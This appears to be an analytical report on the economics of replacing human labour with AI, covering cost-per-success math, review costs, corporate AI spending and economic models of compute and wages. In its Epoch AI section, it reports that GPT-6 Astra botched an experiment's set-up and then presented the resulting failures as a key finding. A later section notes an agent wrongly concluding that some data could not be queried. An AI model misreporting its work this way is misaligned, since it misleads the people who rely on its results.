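The averages also indicate how many problems the expert and the model each did. The competition has 30 problems, so the total bill with o3-mini is about $61. That matches an expert doing three problems for $60 and the model doing the other 27 for about $1 in total, or 3 to 4 cents each. With Llama 3.1 8B, the expert does 23 problems and accounts for almost all of the bill. On this test, models either solved a problem for a tiny fraction of the human price or failed every time, as Cunningham's claim predicts.

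But eight attempts are too few to find the expensive cases. If o3-mini could solve a problem once in 2,000 attempts, each solution would cost about $40, twice the expert's price, and the test would almost certainly record the problem as impossible. It would usually do the same for a problem with a 1% success rate, which the model could solve for $2. Whether a problem is classed as too expensive or impossible therefore depends partly on how many attempts the evaluator makes. Stakenborg gives the extreme example of an 80-hour task that an agent would complete once in 65,536 attempts, at a cost of $124 million, compared with $12,000 for a person.

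Erol and colleagues also tracked the frontier cost as new models came out between May 2024 and February 2025. The part of the cost that was still falling halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME. Because expert labour makes up nearly all of the AIME cost, the AIME rate mostly reflects how fast models took over problems from people, rather than how fast tokens became cheaper.

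The price of labour can also change which model is more economical. When the expert who steps in after a failure is paid at American rates, o1 has a lower average cost on AIME than DeepSeek's R1, at $2.85 against $3.41. At Indian rates, R1 is cheaper, at $0.84 against $1.29. A failure costs less when the expert is paid less, so it makes sense to use a cheaper and less reliable model.

The framework has a flaw that Erol and colleagues demonstrate themselves. They had the small Llama model answer GPQA Diamond questions with a random letter, and its cost per correct answer was $0.0002, far below the $8.07 of the best real model. Random guessing looks cheap because the test tells the buyer for free which guesses are right. If a person has to check each answer at a cost of *r*, the cost per correct answer becomes

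(*C* + *r*)/*R*.

If a person paid $100 an hour spends five minutes checking each answer, a correct answer costs about $33 from the random guesser and $12 from o3-mini, which gets 72% right. Erol and colleagues leave the cost of checking out of their main results, but their framework can include it.

### How many tasks are waiting for lower prices

If Cunningham is right, cheaper computing alone will automate few new tasks. An agent that does a task for 3% of the human cost is already cheaper than the person, and a tenfold price cut saves only another 2.7% of the wage. If the agent cannot do the task, a price cut helps only if it makes many more attempts or much longer reasoning affordable and the agent then succeeds. The date at which AI becomes cheaper than people would then depend mainly on when it first does the work well enough.

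There are exceptions. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a model first reached 87.5% at about 900 times the human price, and it took roughly a year for a model to match that score for less than a person costs. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are already not worth the price of using Claude Fable 5.2. This contradicts Cunningham only if no cheaper model can do those tasks and people are still paid to do them. If a task is worth only 50 cents to a firm, the firm may not pay a person to do it either.

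The exceptions also suggest that the gap is widest on the hardest tasks models can do, where developers use enormous numbers of attempts to show that something is possible. Even there, a tenfold gap would close in 12 to 17 months if prices kept falling at their usual pace, which is short compared with the time a firm may need to trust an agent with the work.

### Professional tasks with the cost of review

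Computing prices matter even less on work that a person has to check. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, measured this on office and professional tasks. The tasks came from experts in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts, who had 14 years of experience on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the models' work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

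An expert took 404 minutes on an average task, at a cost of $361. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper, which works out at about 76 cents. But checking a model's work took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86. If the expert tries the model once and redoes the task whenever the result isn't good enough, the expected cost is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*,

where *M* is the cost of the model, *R* the cost of the review, *H* the cost of the expert doing the task, and *w* the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work. (*R* was the chance of success in the previous formula.) For GPT-5, with *w* at 39%, this comes to $307, which is 15% less than the expert working alone.

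| Model | Share of work preferred to the expert's | Times cheaper, model's bill alone | Times cheaper, one try with review | Times cheaper, retrying until acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

A figure below 1 means that using the model costs more than not using it. GPT-4o costs by far the least to run, but it is the only one of the four that loses money, because checking its work takes $86 of expert time and the experts usually have to redo it. Trying the model saves money only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is about 24% here. o4-mini passes that threshold because its work is better than GPT-4o's, even though it costs more to run.

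Making GPT-5 free would lower the cost of a task from $307 to $306. If each task still needed an $86 review, even a free model whose work was always acceptable would be only 4.2 times cheaper than the expert. There is therefore a middle group of tasks that agents can sometimes do, but not at a profit. People keep those tasks because of the cost of review and failure, which cheaper tokens do not reduce.

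The calculation is unfavourable to the models in some ways. It assumes an expert redoes every task on which a grader preferred another expert's work, although the model's version may still be usable. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing entries, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest as acceptable or better than the human version. If a buyer rejected only the bad and catastrophic ones, about 18% of all tasks would need redoing, the cost would fall to about $151, and the model would make the work 2.4 times cheaper. Some of that saving would come from accepting lower quality. The calculation also omits the review that human work often gets, and the improvement Patwardhan and colleagues would expect when an expert corrects the instructions before a second try.

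Other assumptions favour the models. The last column assumes that retries succeed as often as first attempts, but agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. Each task came with full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving it to work out more of the context. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every serious mistake. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic, or nearly 2% of all its work. If reviewers missed all of these, an average loss of about $3,000 on each would cancel out the $54 saved per task.

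These models are more than a year old, and current ones would get better results. At the same review cost, a model whose work was acceptable 80% of the time would cut the cost of a task to about $159, while the expert costs about 2.3 times as much.

### Holding quality equal

Epoch AI grades models against the standard it applies to its own staff, rather than comparing them with an unknown expert. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which the tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch AI would hand over a task only if a model met all of them.

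A model that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the labour, because it may have met the easier requirements. GPT-6 Astra, for example, set up a pilot experiment with too few tokens for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about those models' abilities. To correct such a report, an employee would need to notice the faulty set-up, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions, which could take almost as long as doing the whole task. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if an employee had submitted it.

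Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two top models on Epoch AI's general capability index, were among the models that fell short of the standard in the November round that Hong reports. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't mean a model's work is as good as an employee's, and a fair cost comparison has to include the cost of bringing that work up to standard.

The value of an agent's work can therefore rise sharply as the work nears the required standard. According to METR's companion note, going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. Epoch AI has seen this with one routine job, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, so Epoch AI dropped the task from its tests and now partly automates it.

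## What companies spend on AI work

In spring 2026, several news reports suggested that AI already cost some companies more than the people who used it. They covered total bills, which show how much computing a company bought but not how much work it got in return. In data from later in the year, the typical firm's AI spending was far below a salary. Companies rarely publish the full cost of an accepted piece of work, which is the figure that matters for judging when AI becomes cheaper than human labour.

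### Reports of bills above payroll

The most quoted remark came from Bryan Catanzaro, vice president of applied deep learning at the chip maker Nvidia, who said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees", according to Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026). But his team develops AI models, so much of its computing probably goes into training and testing them, which nobody could do by hand. Catanzaro did not say what the team produced, or what the same results would have cost with more people and less computing.

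The second story came from Uber, whose chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the company had used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, largely because of Anthropic's Claude Code. Uber had encouraged engineers to use such tools and ranked them on leaderboards by usage. As Willison (2026) points out, Uber would have set that budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become. The overrun therefore shows that the forecast was wrong, not that the work was expensive. According to Quartz (2026), a typical Uber engineer's bill was $150 to $250 a month, and the heaviest users' bills were $500 to $2,000 a month, or at most $24,000 a year.

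A third claim came from Max Linder, a software engineer in Stockholm whose employer pays for the AI use. "I probably spend more than my salary on Claude," Linder said in a New York Times article that The Star (2026) reprinted. This is one person's guess, and it doesn't show whether Linder produced twice as much as before or only a little more.

Like the Uber story, surveys of budget overruns don't show what companies got for the extra money. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) reports that 79% of large companies exceeded their AI budgets in the past year.

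### Spending per employee

Better data come from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment to more than 70,000 US businesses and can see what they pay AI suppliers. Its figures for monthly AI spending per employee are very uneven:

| Firms, ranked by AI spending per employee | June 2026 report | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $7,450 | $10,200 |
| Top 10% | $611 | $801 |
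| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 |

The June figures come from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), which found that even the top 1% spent less than half an engineer's typical salary, and that very few firms, if any, spent as much as a full salary. The first finding implies a typical salary of more than $14,900 a month, so the October figure, from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), is at most about two-thirds of a salary. Spending per employee then fell in all three groups in November, perhaps because of Thanksgiving.

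Some engineers' AI bills could still exceed their pay, because these figures are averages. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. If the same were true of a top firm where half the employees are engineers, it would spend about $14,700 a month on AI for each engineer, close to a full salary.

The figures also include spending that does not replace anyone's work. Ramp counts rented chips as well as tokens and subscriptions, and the top 1% are mostly technology, finance and technical-services firms backed by venture capital. If a start-up sells an AI product, the computing that serves its customers probably counts as AI spending, although its employees would never have done that work.

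### Why bills rise while tokens get cheaper

A company's total spending rises whenever its use of AI grows faster than the price falls. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew by 450%. By that estimate, companies bought 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price, so their spending rose 2.75-fold. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal.

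Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, divides Uber's bill into six factors:

users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token.

Between February and August 2026, Uber's weekly users of AI agents increased sevenfold and their total weekly requests increased 9.4-fold, so most of the growth in requests came from more people using the agents. The middle factors rise when engineers give agents longer tasks.

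Companies also move to more expensive models as they gain experience. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that models priced above $15 per million output tokens make up 25% of a firm's AI spending after the first month in which it spends $100, and 64% by month 21. This partly offsets the price cuts. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. That is a rate of about threefold a year, while the price of a fixed capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. The March price was a peak, and some of the fall came from firms choosing cheaper models, so price cuts alone would have produced a slower decline.

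Some of the spending is waste. One engineer quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* described asking an AI questions that the documentation already answered, and having it build features only to throw them away, to avoid looking like they used too little AI. More often, nobody notices the waste. Uber found that descriptions of more than 100 installed tools added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to the start of a session, and the agent sent them again at every turn whether or not it used the tools. In one test, an agent used 1.4 million tokens to run a database query and read the full result. When a short script ran the same query and returned only a summary, the agent used 900.

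Prompt caching can also waste money if a company stores text for the wrong length of time. Storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, storing it for an hour costs twice the normal price, and reading it back costs a tenth. If an engineer takes two ten-minute breaks, the five-minute store expires both times, so the company stores the text three times and pays 3 × 1.25 = 3.75 times the normal price. With the one-hour store, it stores the text once and reads it back twice, which costs 2 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.2 times the normal price. Uber's engineers often paused for more than five minutes, so Uber switched to the one-hour store.

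Changes like these helped Uber stop its bill from growing. With the model held fixed, the cost per 1,000 requests fell by 34% from its peak and the cost per session by 52%. Constellation Research's *Uber controls token spend, outlines AI use cases* reports that Uber's finance chief told investors in August that total AI spending was broadly stable. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) sets this stable spending beside the 9.4-fold growth in requests, but the growth began in February and the stable spending in April. When the cost per request falls by 34%, the same budget covers only about 52% more requests, so any growth beyond that since April must have relied on cheaper models.

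Even if Uber's bill stayed at April's level, it would be far above the original plan, because the company had spent a year's budget in about four months, at least three times the planned rate. Naga credited engineering for the improvement and denied that Uber had restricted access. But Willison quotes a Bloomberg report that Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, which may have held back the heaviest users.

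### Dividing the bill by the output

Even an AI bill larger than a salary can lower the cost of each unit of work. Suppose an engineer costs $15,000 a month and completes 20 accepted code changes, at $750 each. Adding $20,000 of AI raises the monthly total to $35,000. If the engineer then completes 60 changes, each costs $583, 22% less than before, but if the engineer completes only 30, each costs $1,167. The company breaks even at about 47 changes, as long as the extra changes are worth as much as the old ones.

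Agents account for more than 70% of the code changes that Uber's engineers submit, but in May its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, could not yet connect the growth in AI use to an increase in useful features for customers. More code changes may not mean more useful features, because engineers can split the same work into smaller changes or fix minor problems they would previously have ignored.

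Uber tracks better measures for the agents it runs automatically, including the cost per merged change (one that has become part of Uber's code), the cost per code review, and how often engineers have to undo a change. But Medisetty gives no figure for the cost per merged change, and the published cost per session is a poor substitute. If engineers split a job that used to take one long session into two short ones, the cost per session halves but the job costs the same.

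*Our AI agent experience* (Cohen, 2026) gives one of the few costs for a finished job. An agency quoted $60,000 to build a new website for a company in which the article's two authors had an interest. Three of the company's employees, who had never built a website, made it with AI agents in three days, using a few hundred dollars of tokens. At $100 an hour, their 72 hours of work would cost $7,200, bringing the total to about $7,500, an eighth of the quote. Tokens would account for about 4% of that total.

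The comparison probably exaggerates the saving. An agency's quote includes its profit and overheads, and a freelancer might have charged much less. Only the authors, who both run businesses connected with AI, judged the quality. They also chose the example to argue against limits on AI spending, so it is unlikely to be typical.

Sellers may eventually make the cost per result easier to see. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that the company would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. OpenAI would then cover the cost of failed attempts, although customers would still need to check that the work was good enough.

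### Integration, review and mistakes

Uber's six-factor formula leaves out the people who make its agents useful. Uber connected its agents to more than 1,000 tool servers and used information from over 30 internal systems to build a searchable map of its code, data and past incidents. In one comparison, an agent with the map found the right data table in 38 seconds, while the same model without it searched for 20 minutes and wrongly concluded that nobody could query the data.

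Medisetty thanks a core team of 32 people. If they all worked on these systems full time at $150 an hour, they would cost about $9.6 million a year. Uber has about 5,000 engineers, according to IET, so the team would cost $160 a month per engineer, about as much as a typical engineer's token bill in the spring. For a firm with 50 engineers, building the same systems would cost $16,000 a month per engineer. It would be better off buying a simpler product, even if the firm's agents then wasted more tokens.

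Unlike set-up, review adds a cost to every task, and in the *GDPval* study it cost over a hundred times as much as running GPT-5. Mistakes that reach customers can cost even more. Customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could classify in October, up from 0.8% in June, and Kharazian expects them to choose fast, cheap models. Suppose such a model answers a message for 5 cents but wrongly grants a $50 refund once in every 200 messages. The refunds add an average of 25 cents per message, bringing the total to 30 cents. A model that cost twice as much but made half as many mistakes would reduce the total to 22.5 cents.

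### How much work in computer vision is worth automating

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have studied fixed costs most closely in computer vision, where software interprets images. In 2024, Svanberg and colleagues estimated that automation would be cost-effective for only 23% of vision work in the United States, measured by workers' pay. Their estimate applies to the older practice of building a special vision system for one task, where the main obstacle is the cost of development. Fortune cited the figure to support executives who complained that AI cost more than their staff, but it is weak evidence about token bills.

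*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) is a successor study in which firms can also automate part of a task. It covers 420 tasks, such as inspecting baggage or identifying animals, in 263 occupations. The accuracy each task requires comes from a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts. The researchers used GPT-4o to estimate how many separate judgements each task involves and how many categories each judgement has, then checked the answers by hand.

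A firm in their model saves money if

*δ* × *r* × *W* > *K*,

where *W* is what it pays people to do the task, *δ* is the share of the task that depends on sight, *r* is the share of that visual work the system replaces, and *K* is the full cost of the system. *K* includes a fixed cost for engineers, the cost of training data and computation, and the cost of running the system.

To estimate *r*, Li and colleagues treat visual work as reducing uncertainty:

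*r* = (*H*₀ − *H*₁) / (*H*₀ − *H*₂).

*H*₀ is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, *H*₁ is what remains after the AI's answer, and *H*₂ is what remains when the work meets the required accuracy. If these are 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05, the system does about 85% of the work, and a person does the rest. This assumes that the person's time shrinks in proportion to the remaining uncertainty. But someone who cannot tell which answers are wrong may have to look at every image again, which would make partial automation less attractive than it is in the model.

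The last part of the work is the most expensive to automate. In the model, a small system that chooses between two categories replaces 80% of the labour. A system with 20 times as many parameters, trained for five times as many steps on four times as much data, replaces 91%. With 500 categories, the same expansion raises the share from 35% to 75%. A firm stops improving the system when the next gain in accuracy would cost more than the labour it saves, so it often keeps people to do the rest.

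If each firm has to build its own system, automation saves money on only 10.8% of the vision work, with 2.4% in fully automated tasks and 8.4% in partly automated ones. Over 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most are too small to recover the fixed cost. For example, if a system costs $200,000 a year and replaces 90% of a $50,000 task, a firm using it alone loses $155,000. If 100 firms share the system, each pays $2,000 and saves a net $43,000.

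The share worth automating rises to 96.7% when all firms in an industry group share a system, and to 99.6% when the whole economy does. In the last case, 95.8% of the work is in fully automated tasks. Li and colleagues still conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, but their figures support this only if firms keep building separate systems or if adapting a shared system to each workplace is expensive. The model divides the development cost among all users and adds only the cost of use for each one, so it omits local integration costs like those Uber had to pay.

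The 10.8% is also less than half of Svanberg and colleagues' 23%, even though firms in the new model can automate part of a task. That option should make automation more attractive, so the lower figure probably comes from other inputs, such as the new accuracy targets. Estimates for separate firms are evidently sensitive to these assumptions.

Companies that use general language models are closer to the case of a shared system, since developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic spread the cost of training over millions of users. Each company still has to pay for its own integration and review. Even with one system for the whole economy, the tasks worth automating with computer vision would make up less than 4% of total US labour costs, because most jobs involve little work that depends on sight alone. Airport baggage screeners are near the top, spending 24% of their working time on such work.

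### Effects on hiring

Some companies already weigh AI spending against staff. Macdonald said that Uber's engineering department would have to compare the cost of tokens with headcount, and Quartz reports that Uber slowed hiring to offset its AI bill. But slower hiring does not show that agents did the work for less than new employees would have, because a company with a fixed budget has to cut something when one bill rises.

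Cohen describes a more direct substitution. One of the authors' companies had planned to hire several junior marketing staff at about $60,000 each, but instead hired one person at a considerably higher salary to work with AI. The article doesn't give the number of planned jobs or the new salary, so readers can't calculate the saving.

Most AI use still seems to need employees. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that Sunday's share of weekly token use among Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. Agents running continuously would use about 14% of their tokens on Sundays. But agents that start automatically can also follow the working week. At Uber, a growing share of sessions start without a person, for example when an agent reviews new code, which engineers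 submit mostly on weekdays. The low Sunday share is therefore better evidence against agents that run continuously than against agents that work unsupervised.

Companies that buy AI have generally not reduced their staff. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) reports on a study of more than 21,000 US firms in which those that adopted AI increased employment by 10%, including entry-level jobs. Firms that are already growing may be more willing to try AI, so adopting it may not have caused the hiring. Employment can also grow when AI is cheaper than people at particular tasks, because a firm whose costs fall can sell more and hire people for the work that agents cannot do.

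## Economic models of when automation becomes cheaper

Forecasts of when AI will undercut human labour depend on assumptions about how quickly computing gets cheaper, how long a task agents can handle, how much review their work needs, and how prices and wages react once firms start to switch. Simple formulas can combine these assumptions, but the inputs are uncertain, so the dates in the worked examples below are only illustrative.

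### How long a price takes to reach the wage

Suppose a capability first costs *R* times as much as a person, and its cost then falls by a factor of *r* every year. After *t* years it costs *R*/*r*^*t* times as much as a person, so it breaks even after

*t* = ln *R* / ln *r*

years. If *R* is 1 or less, there is no wait.

Ord's disputed top figure for o3 gives an *R* of about 2.9. The wait is 8 months if prices fall fivefold a year, but two years if they fall 1.7-fold a year, as the price of reaching the lowest scores on GPQA Diamond did.

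| First cost, compared with a person | Wait if *r* = 1.7 | Wait if *r* = 5 | Wait if *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 4.3 years | 17 months | 1 year |
| 100 times | 8.7 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 13 years | 4.3 years | 3 years |

Every tenfold increase in the starting cost adds the same amount of time to the wait. If *r* is 5, a forecaster who gets the starting cost wrong by a factor of ten will be off by 17 months. Using an *r* of 5 when the true rate is 1.7 is usually a worse mistake, because the real wait is then three times as long as the forecast.

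A constant *r* is a simplification, because the first system to do something is often very wasteful. The larger o3 run on ARC-AGI-1 cost about 900 times as much as a person. If costs fall tenfold a year, the formula gives almost three years to reach human cost, but it took only about one.

In *Discussion*, a reply to an economic model described below, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) expect some waits to be much longer. They cite a 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. At that rate (*r* = 2), a ten-year wait means that automation starts out about 1,000 times as expensive as a person, and a twenty-year wait means about a million times. Such ratios are plausible when a firm has to build a special system for a task on which it spends very little, but less likely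 when it can use a general language model that someone else has already trained.

Thompson and colleagues also pointed to ARC-AGI-2. In August 2025, the best AI system solved 16% of its puzzles, compared with 62% for the average person, even though the cost per puzzle had risen more than a thousandfold. They thought that beating people on such tasks could take many orders of magnitude more computing. Less than a year later, DeepSeek's V4 Flash solved 61% for four cents a puzzle.

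### When the tasks get longer as well

The waiting-time formula applies to one task, but agents keep moving on to longer ones. Suppose the computing for a task that takes a person *T* hours costs *c* × *T*^*β*. If *β* is 1, a task twice as long costs twice as much, and if *β* is 2, it costs four times as much. A person paid *w* an hour costs *w* × *T*, so the cost ratio is

(*c*/*w*) × *T*^(*β* − 1).

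Now let the time horizon grow *g*-fold a year while *c* falls *r*-fold. For tasks at the horizon, the cost ratio is multiplied each year by *g*^(*β* − 1)/*r*. It falls only if

*r* > *g*^(*β* − 1).

With *g* at 10, as in the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, and *r* at 5, the results depend on *β* as follows:

| *β* | Yearly change in the cost ratio at the horizon |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | falls 5-fold |
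| 1.3 | falls 2.5-fold |
| 1.7 | stays the same |
| 2.0 | doubles |

Measurements by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that *β* is no higher than 1 for token use, while an agent that rereads its whole history at every step would have a *β* close to 2.

The right value of *r* is also uncertain. Studies of falling prices usually track the cheapest model that matches an old score, and that model may be unable to do the longest tasks. For this condition, *r* should instead measure how much less the newest model costs than last year's on a task of a given length. If *r* were 1.7 instead of 5, the cost ratio at the horizon would rise whenever *β* was above 1.23.

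A rising ratio may still take years to matter. If computing now costs 3% of what a person costs, as in the reply to Ord, and the ratio doubles every year, the two costs would be equal after about five years. By then the horizon would have grown about 100,000-fold, from a working week to roughly 2,000 years of work, and one of the trends would surely have changed. But computing might already cost half as much as an employee who knows the code, and then the costs would be equal after one doubling.

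Growth in the horizon affects only the cost of the longest tasks. A firm whose jobs always take a week gets the full fivefold price cut every year, whatever *β* is.

### The limit that review sets

Cheaper computing cannot bring about a crossover if checking the work takes as long as doing it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, build this into a model of the whole economy. In their model, a person needs one hour for each task. A firm gives the task to AI if

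*p* × *k*/*γ* + *w* × *v* < *w*.

Here *k* is the computing the task requires, including retries, *γ* is the efficiency of AI, and *p* is the price of computing. The review share, *v*, is the time people spend checking and correcting the AI's work for each acceptable result, as a fraction of the time they would need to do the task themselves. The computing therefore has to cost less than (1 − *v*) × *w*, and the waiting time becomes

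*t* = ln(*R*/(1 − *v*)) / ln *r*.

The next table applies this to an engineer who costs $120 an hour and an agent whose computing cost starts at $350 an hour and falls to a fifth of its previous level each year.

| Review share | Most the firm can pay for computing | Wait | Saving if computing were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $120 | 8 months | 100% |
| 0.25 | $90 | 10 months | 75% |
| 0.5 | $60 | 13 months | 50% |
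| 0.9 | $12 | 25 months | 10% |
| 1 | nothing | no crossover | none |

Esposito and Zhang assume that *v* is 0.20 for every task. The *GDPval* results imply a much higher value for GPT-5, about 0.85, counting both the checking and the tasks an expert would have to redo. For a model whose work was acceptable 80% of the time, *v* would be about 0.44.

The review share also varies between kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would have a time horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need little originality. If a program does the checking, *v* is close to zero. *METR Time Horizons* mentions that keeping many backups can also reduce the need for review, because people can then undo an agent's mistakes. This suits data analysis much better than military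 operations. So even if two tasks take a person equally long, automation could become cheaper than human labour years earlier for one than for the other.

Firms also have to allow for mistakes that get past review. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) compares the costs of people and AI after adding a charge for risk to each. The risks for people include errors, absence and resignations, while those for AI are unreliable output, breaches of rules and damage to the firm's reputation. The cost of AI also includes a share of its development cost, which shrinks as the firm uses the AI more often.

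For example, suppose an AI result costs $40 including review, and one in 1,000 contains an error that costs the firm $100,000. Errors add an average of $100 per task, for a total of $140. If a person costs $120 per task and makes the same error once in 10,000 tasks, the total is $130, so the person is cheaper. Halving the AI's error rate would lower its total to $90, while making computing and review free would lower it only to $100.

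In this model, a firm gives each task entirely to a person or to AI, whichever is cheaper, so a small change in cost can move the whole task from one to the other. People and AI share a task only if their costs are equal or a rule requires some human involvement. Banerjee and colleagues assume AI costs never rise and human costs stay the same, so once AI is cheaper, it stays cheaper. Both assumptions could fail if many firms switch at the same time.

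### When demand raises the price of computing

If AI undercuts people at many tasks at once, firms will want far more chips than anyone has built, and the price of computing could rise. In Esposito and Zhang's model, suppliers offer a quantity *X* of computing at price *p*, where

*X* = *κ* × *p*^*η*.

The constant *κ* represents the existing infrastructure, and *η* is the elasticity of supply, which measures how strongly suppliers respond to price. If *η* is 1, the main assumption, firms must pay twice the price per unit to get twice as much computing. For the same doubling, the price rises by 19% if *η* is 4 and 16-fold if *η* is 0.25.

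This can undo much of the gain from better algorithms. Suppose that in one year the computing needed for a task falls fivefold and firms automate 20 times as many tasks, so total use of computing quadruples. Suppose also that new data centres would supply 2.6 times as much computing at the old price, the growth rate that METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes for AI development until 2029. If *η* is 1, the price of computing rises by 54%, and the cost of a task falls 3.3-fold instead of fivefold. If *η* is 0.25, the price rises 5.6-fold, and the task costs 12% more than before. Demand would probably grow less at that price, so the example overstates the likely rise.

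The token prices that Ramp's customers paid fell between March and September 2026. This does not show that chips became cheaper to rent, because a seller can absorb a higher rent by accepting a smaller profit.

A single rise in chip rents would not delay the crossover by much. If the rent for an H100 went from $2 to $3 an hour and sellers passed on the whole increase, the crossover would come three months later with *r* at 5 and nine months later with *r* at 1.7. Rents would have to keep rising to change the trend.

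*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, includes two reasons why the supply of computing might respond slowly. Adjustment costs make it more expensive to expand computing capacity quickly than slowly. The model also divides computing between training and inference, so chips that serve customers are not available to train the next model. Automation raises output, which pays for more investment in chips and research. The price of computing and the arrival of new capabilities therefore depend on each other, whereas the waiting-time formula treats them as separate.

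Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing will keep getting cheaper for long. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Graphics chips, which run most AI, have kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to meet the same physical limits, and they add that algorithms have theoretical limits too. If chips and algorithms both stopped improving, *r* would fall to about 1, and any capability that still cost more than a person would remain more expensive.

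### When wages fall

Accepting lower pay could keep workers cheaper than AI only briefly if AI costs keep falling at current rates. If the cost of AI falls fivefold a year, wages would have to fall by 80% a year to keep up. An engineer on $120 an hour would earn $24 after one year and $4.80 after two. A single 50% pay cut would delay the crossover by five months. Lower wages make review cheaper, but they also reduce what a firm can afford to spend on computing. With a review share of 0.9, halving the wage lowers that amount from $12 to $6.

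Lower wages and more expensive computing can limit how many tasks AI takes over. Esposito and Zhang simulate a sudden 50% improvement in AI's efficiency, together with a 25% cut in part of the effort needed to start a new product. AI does 20% of tasks at first, and its share would rise to 30% if wages and the price of computing stayed the same. In the version where existing products take time to find more customers, wages immediately fall by 9%, and the model's parameters imply that the price of computing rises by about 7%. As a result, AI's share initially rises only to about 25%, about half the increase it would otherwise have been.

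The fall in wages is temporary and depends on how quickly firms can sell more. If they can expand immediately, wages rise by 2.7% at once and are 4.4% higher after 15 years, because cheaper production and new products increase the demand for workers. If the improvement spreads over seven years, wages fall by only 0.1%, even when firms expand slowly. The size of the improvement is also an assumption, and is small compared with a fivefold annual fall in cost.

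In these simulations, workers gain less when computing is scarce. After 15 years, wages are 5.8% higher when the supply of computing responds strongly to price, but 3.7% higher when it responds weakly. Scarce computing slows automation, but it also slows the growth in output that raises demand for labour.

### Restrepo's model of wages tied to computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where wages would settle if AI could do every kind of work. Restrepo calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that for each kind of work, some finite amount of computing can replace a person. That amount may be so large that using a person still makes more sense. The model also assumes that the supply of computing grows without limit.

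The amount of work of one kind that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing assigned to the work, and *α* is the computing needed to replace one unit of labour. A person who does one unit of this work frees *α* units of computing for other uses. If a unit of computing produces output worth *A*, the person's work is worth *A* × *α*. Workers move to whichever of their possible tasks has the highest *α*, since that is where they save the most computing. In the long run, this sets their wage at *A* × *α* for that task, or below it if the task is one that nobody finds worth automating.

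Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. An H100 performs about 10^15 and rents for about $2 an hour. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain performs, it would take 10 to 1,000 of these chips, and the wage would settle at roughly $20 to $2,000 an hour at today's rental prices. On the software tasks they completed, METR's agents cost about $3.60 for each hour the work would take a human, so *α* for similar work may already be much lower than these brain estimates suggest.

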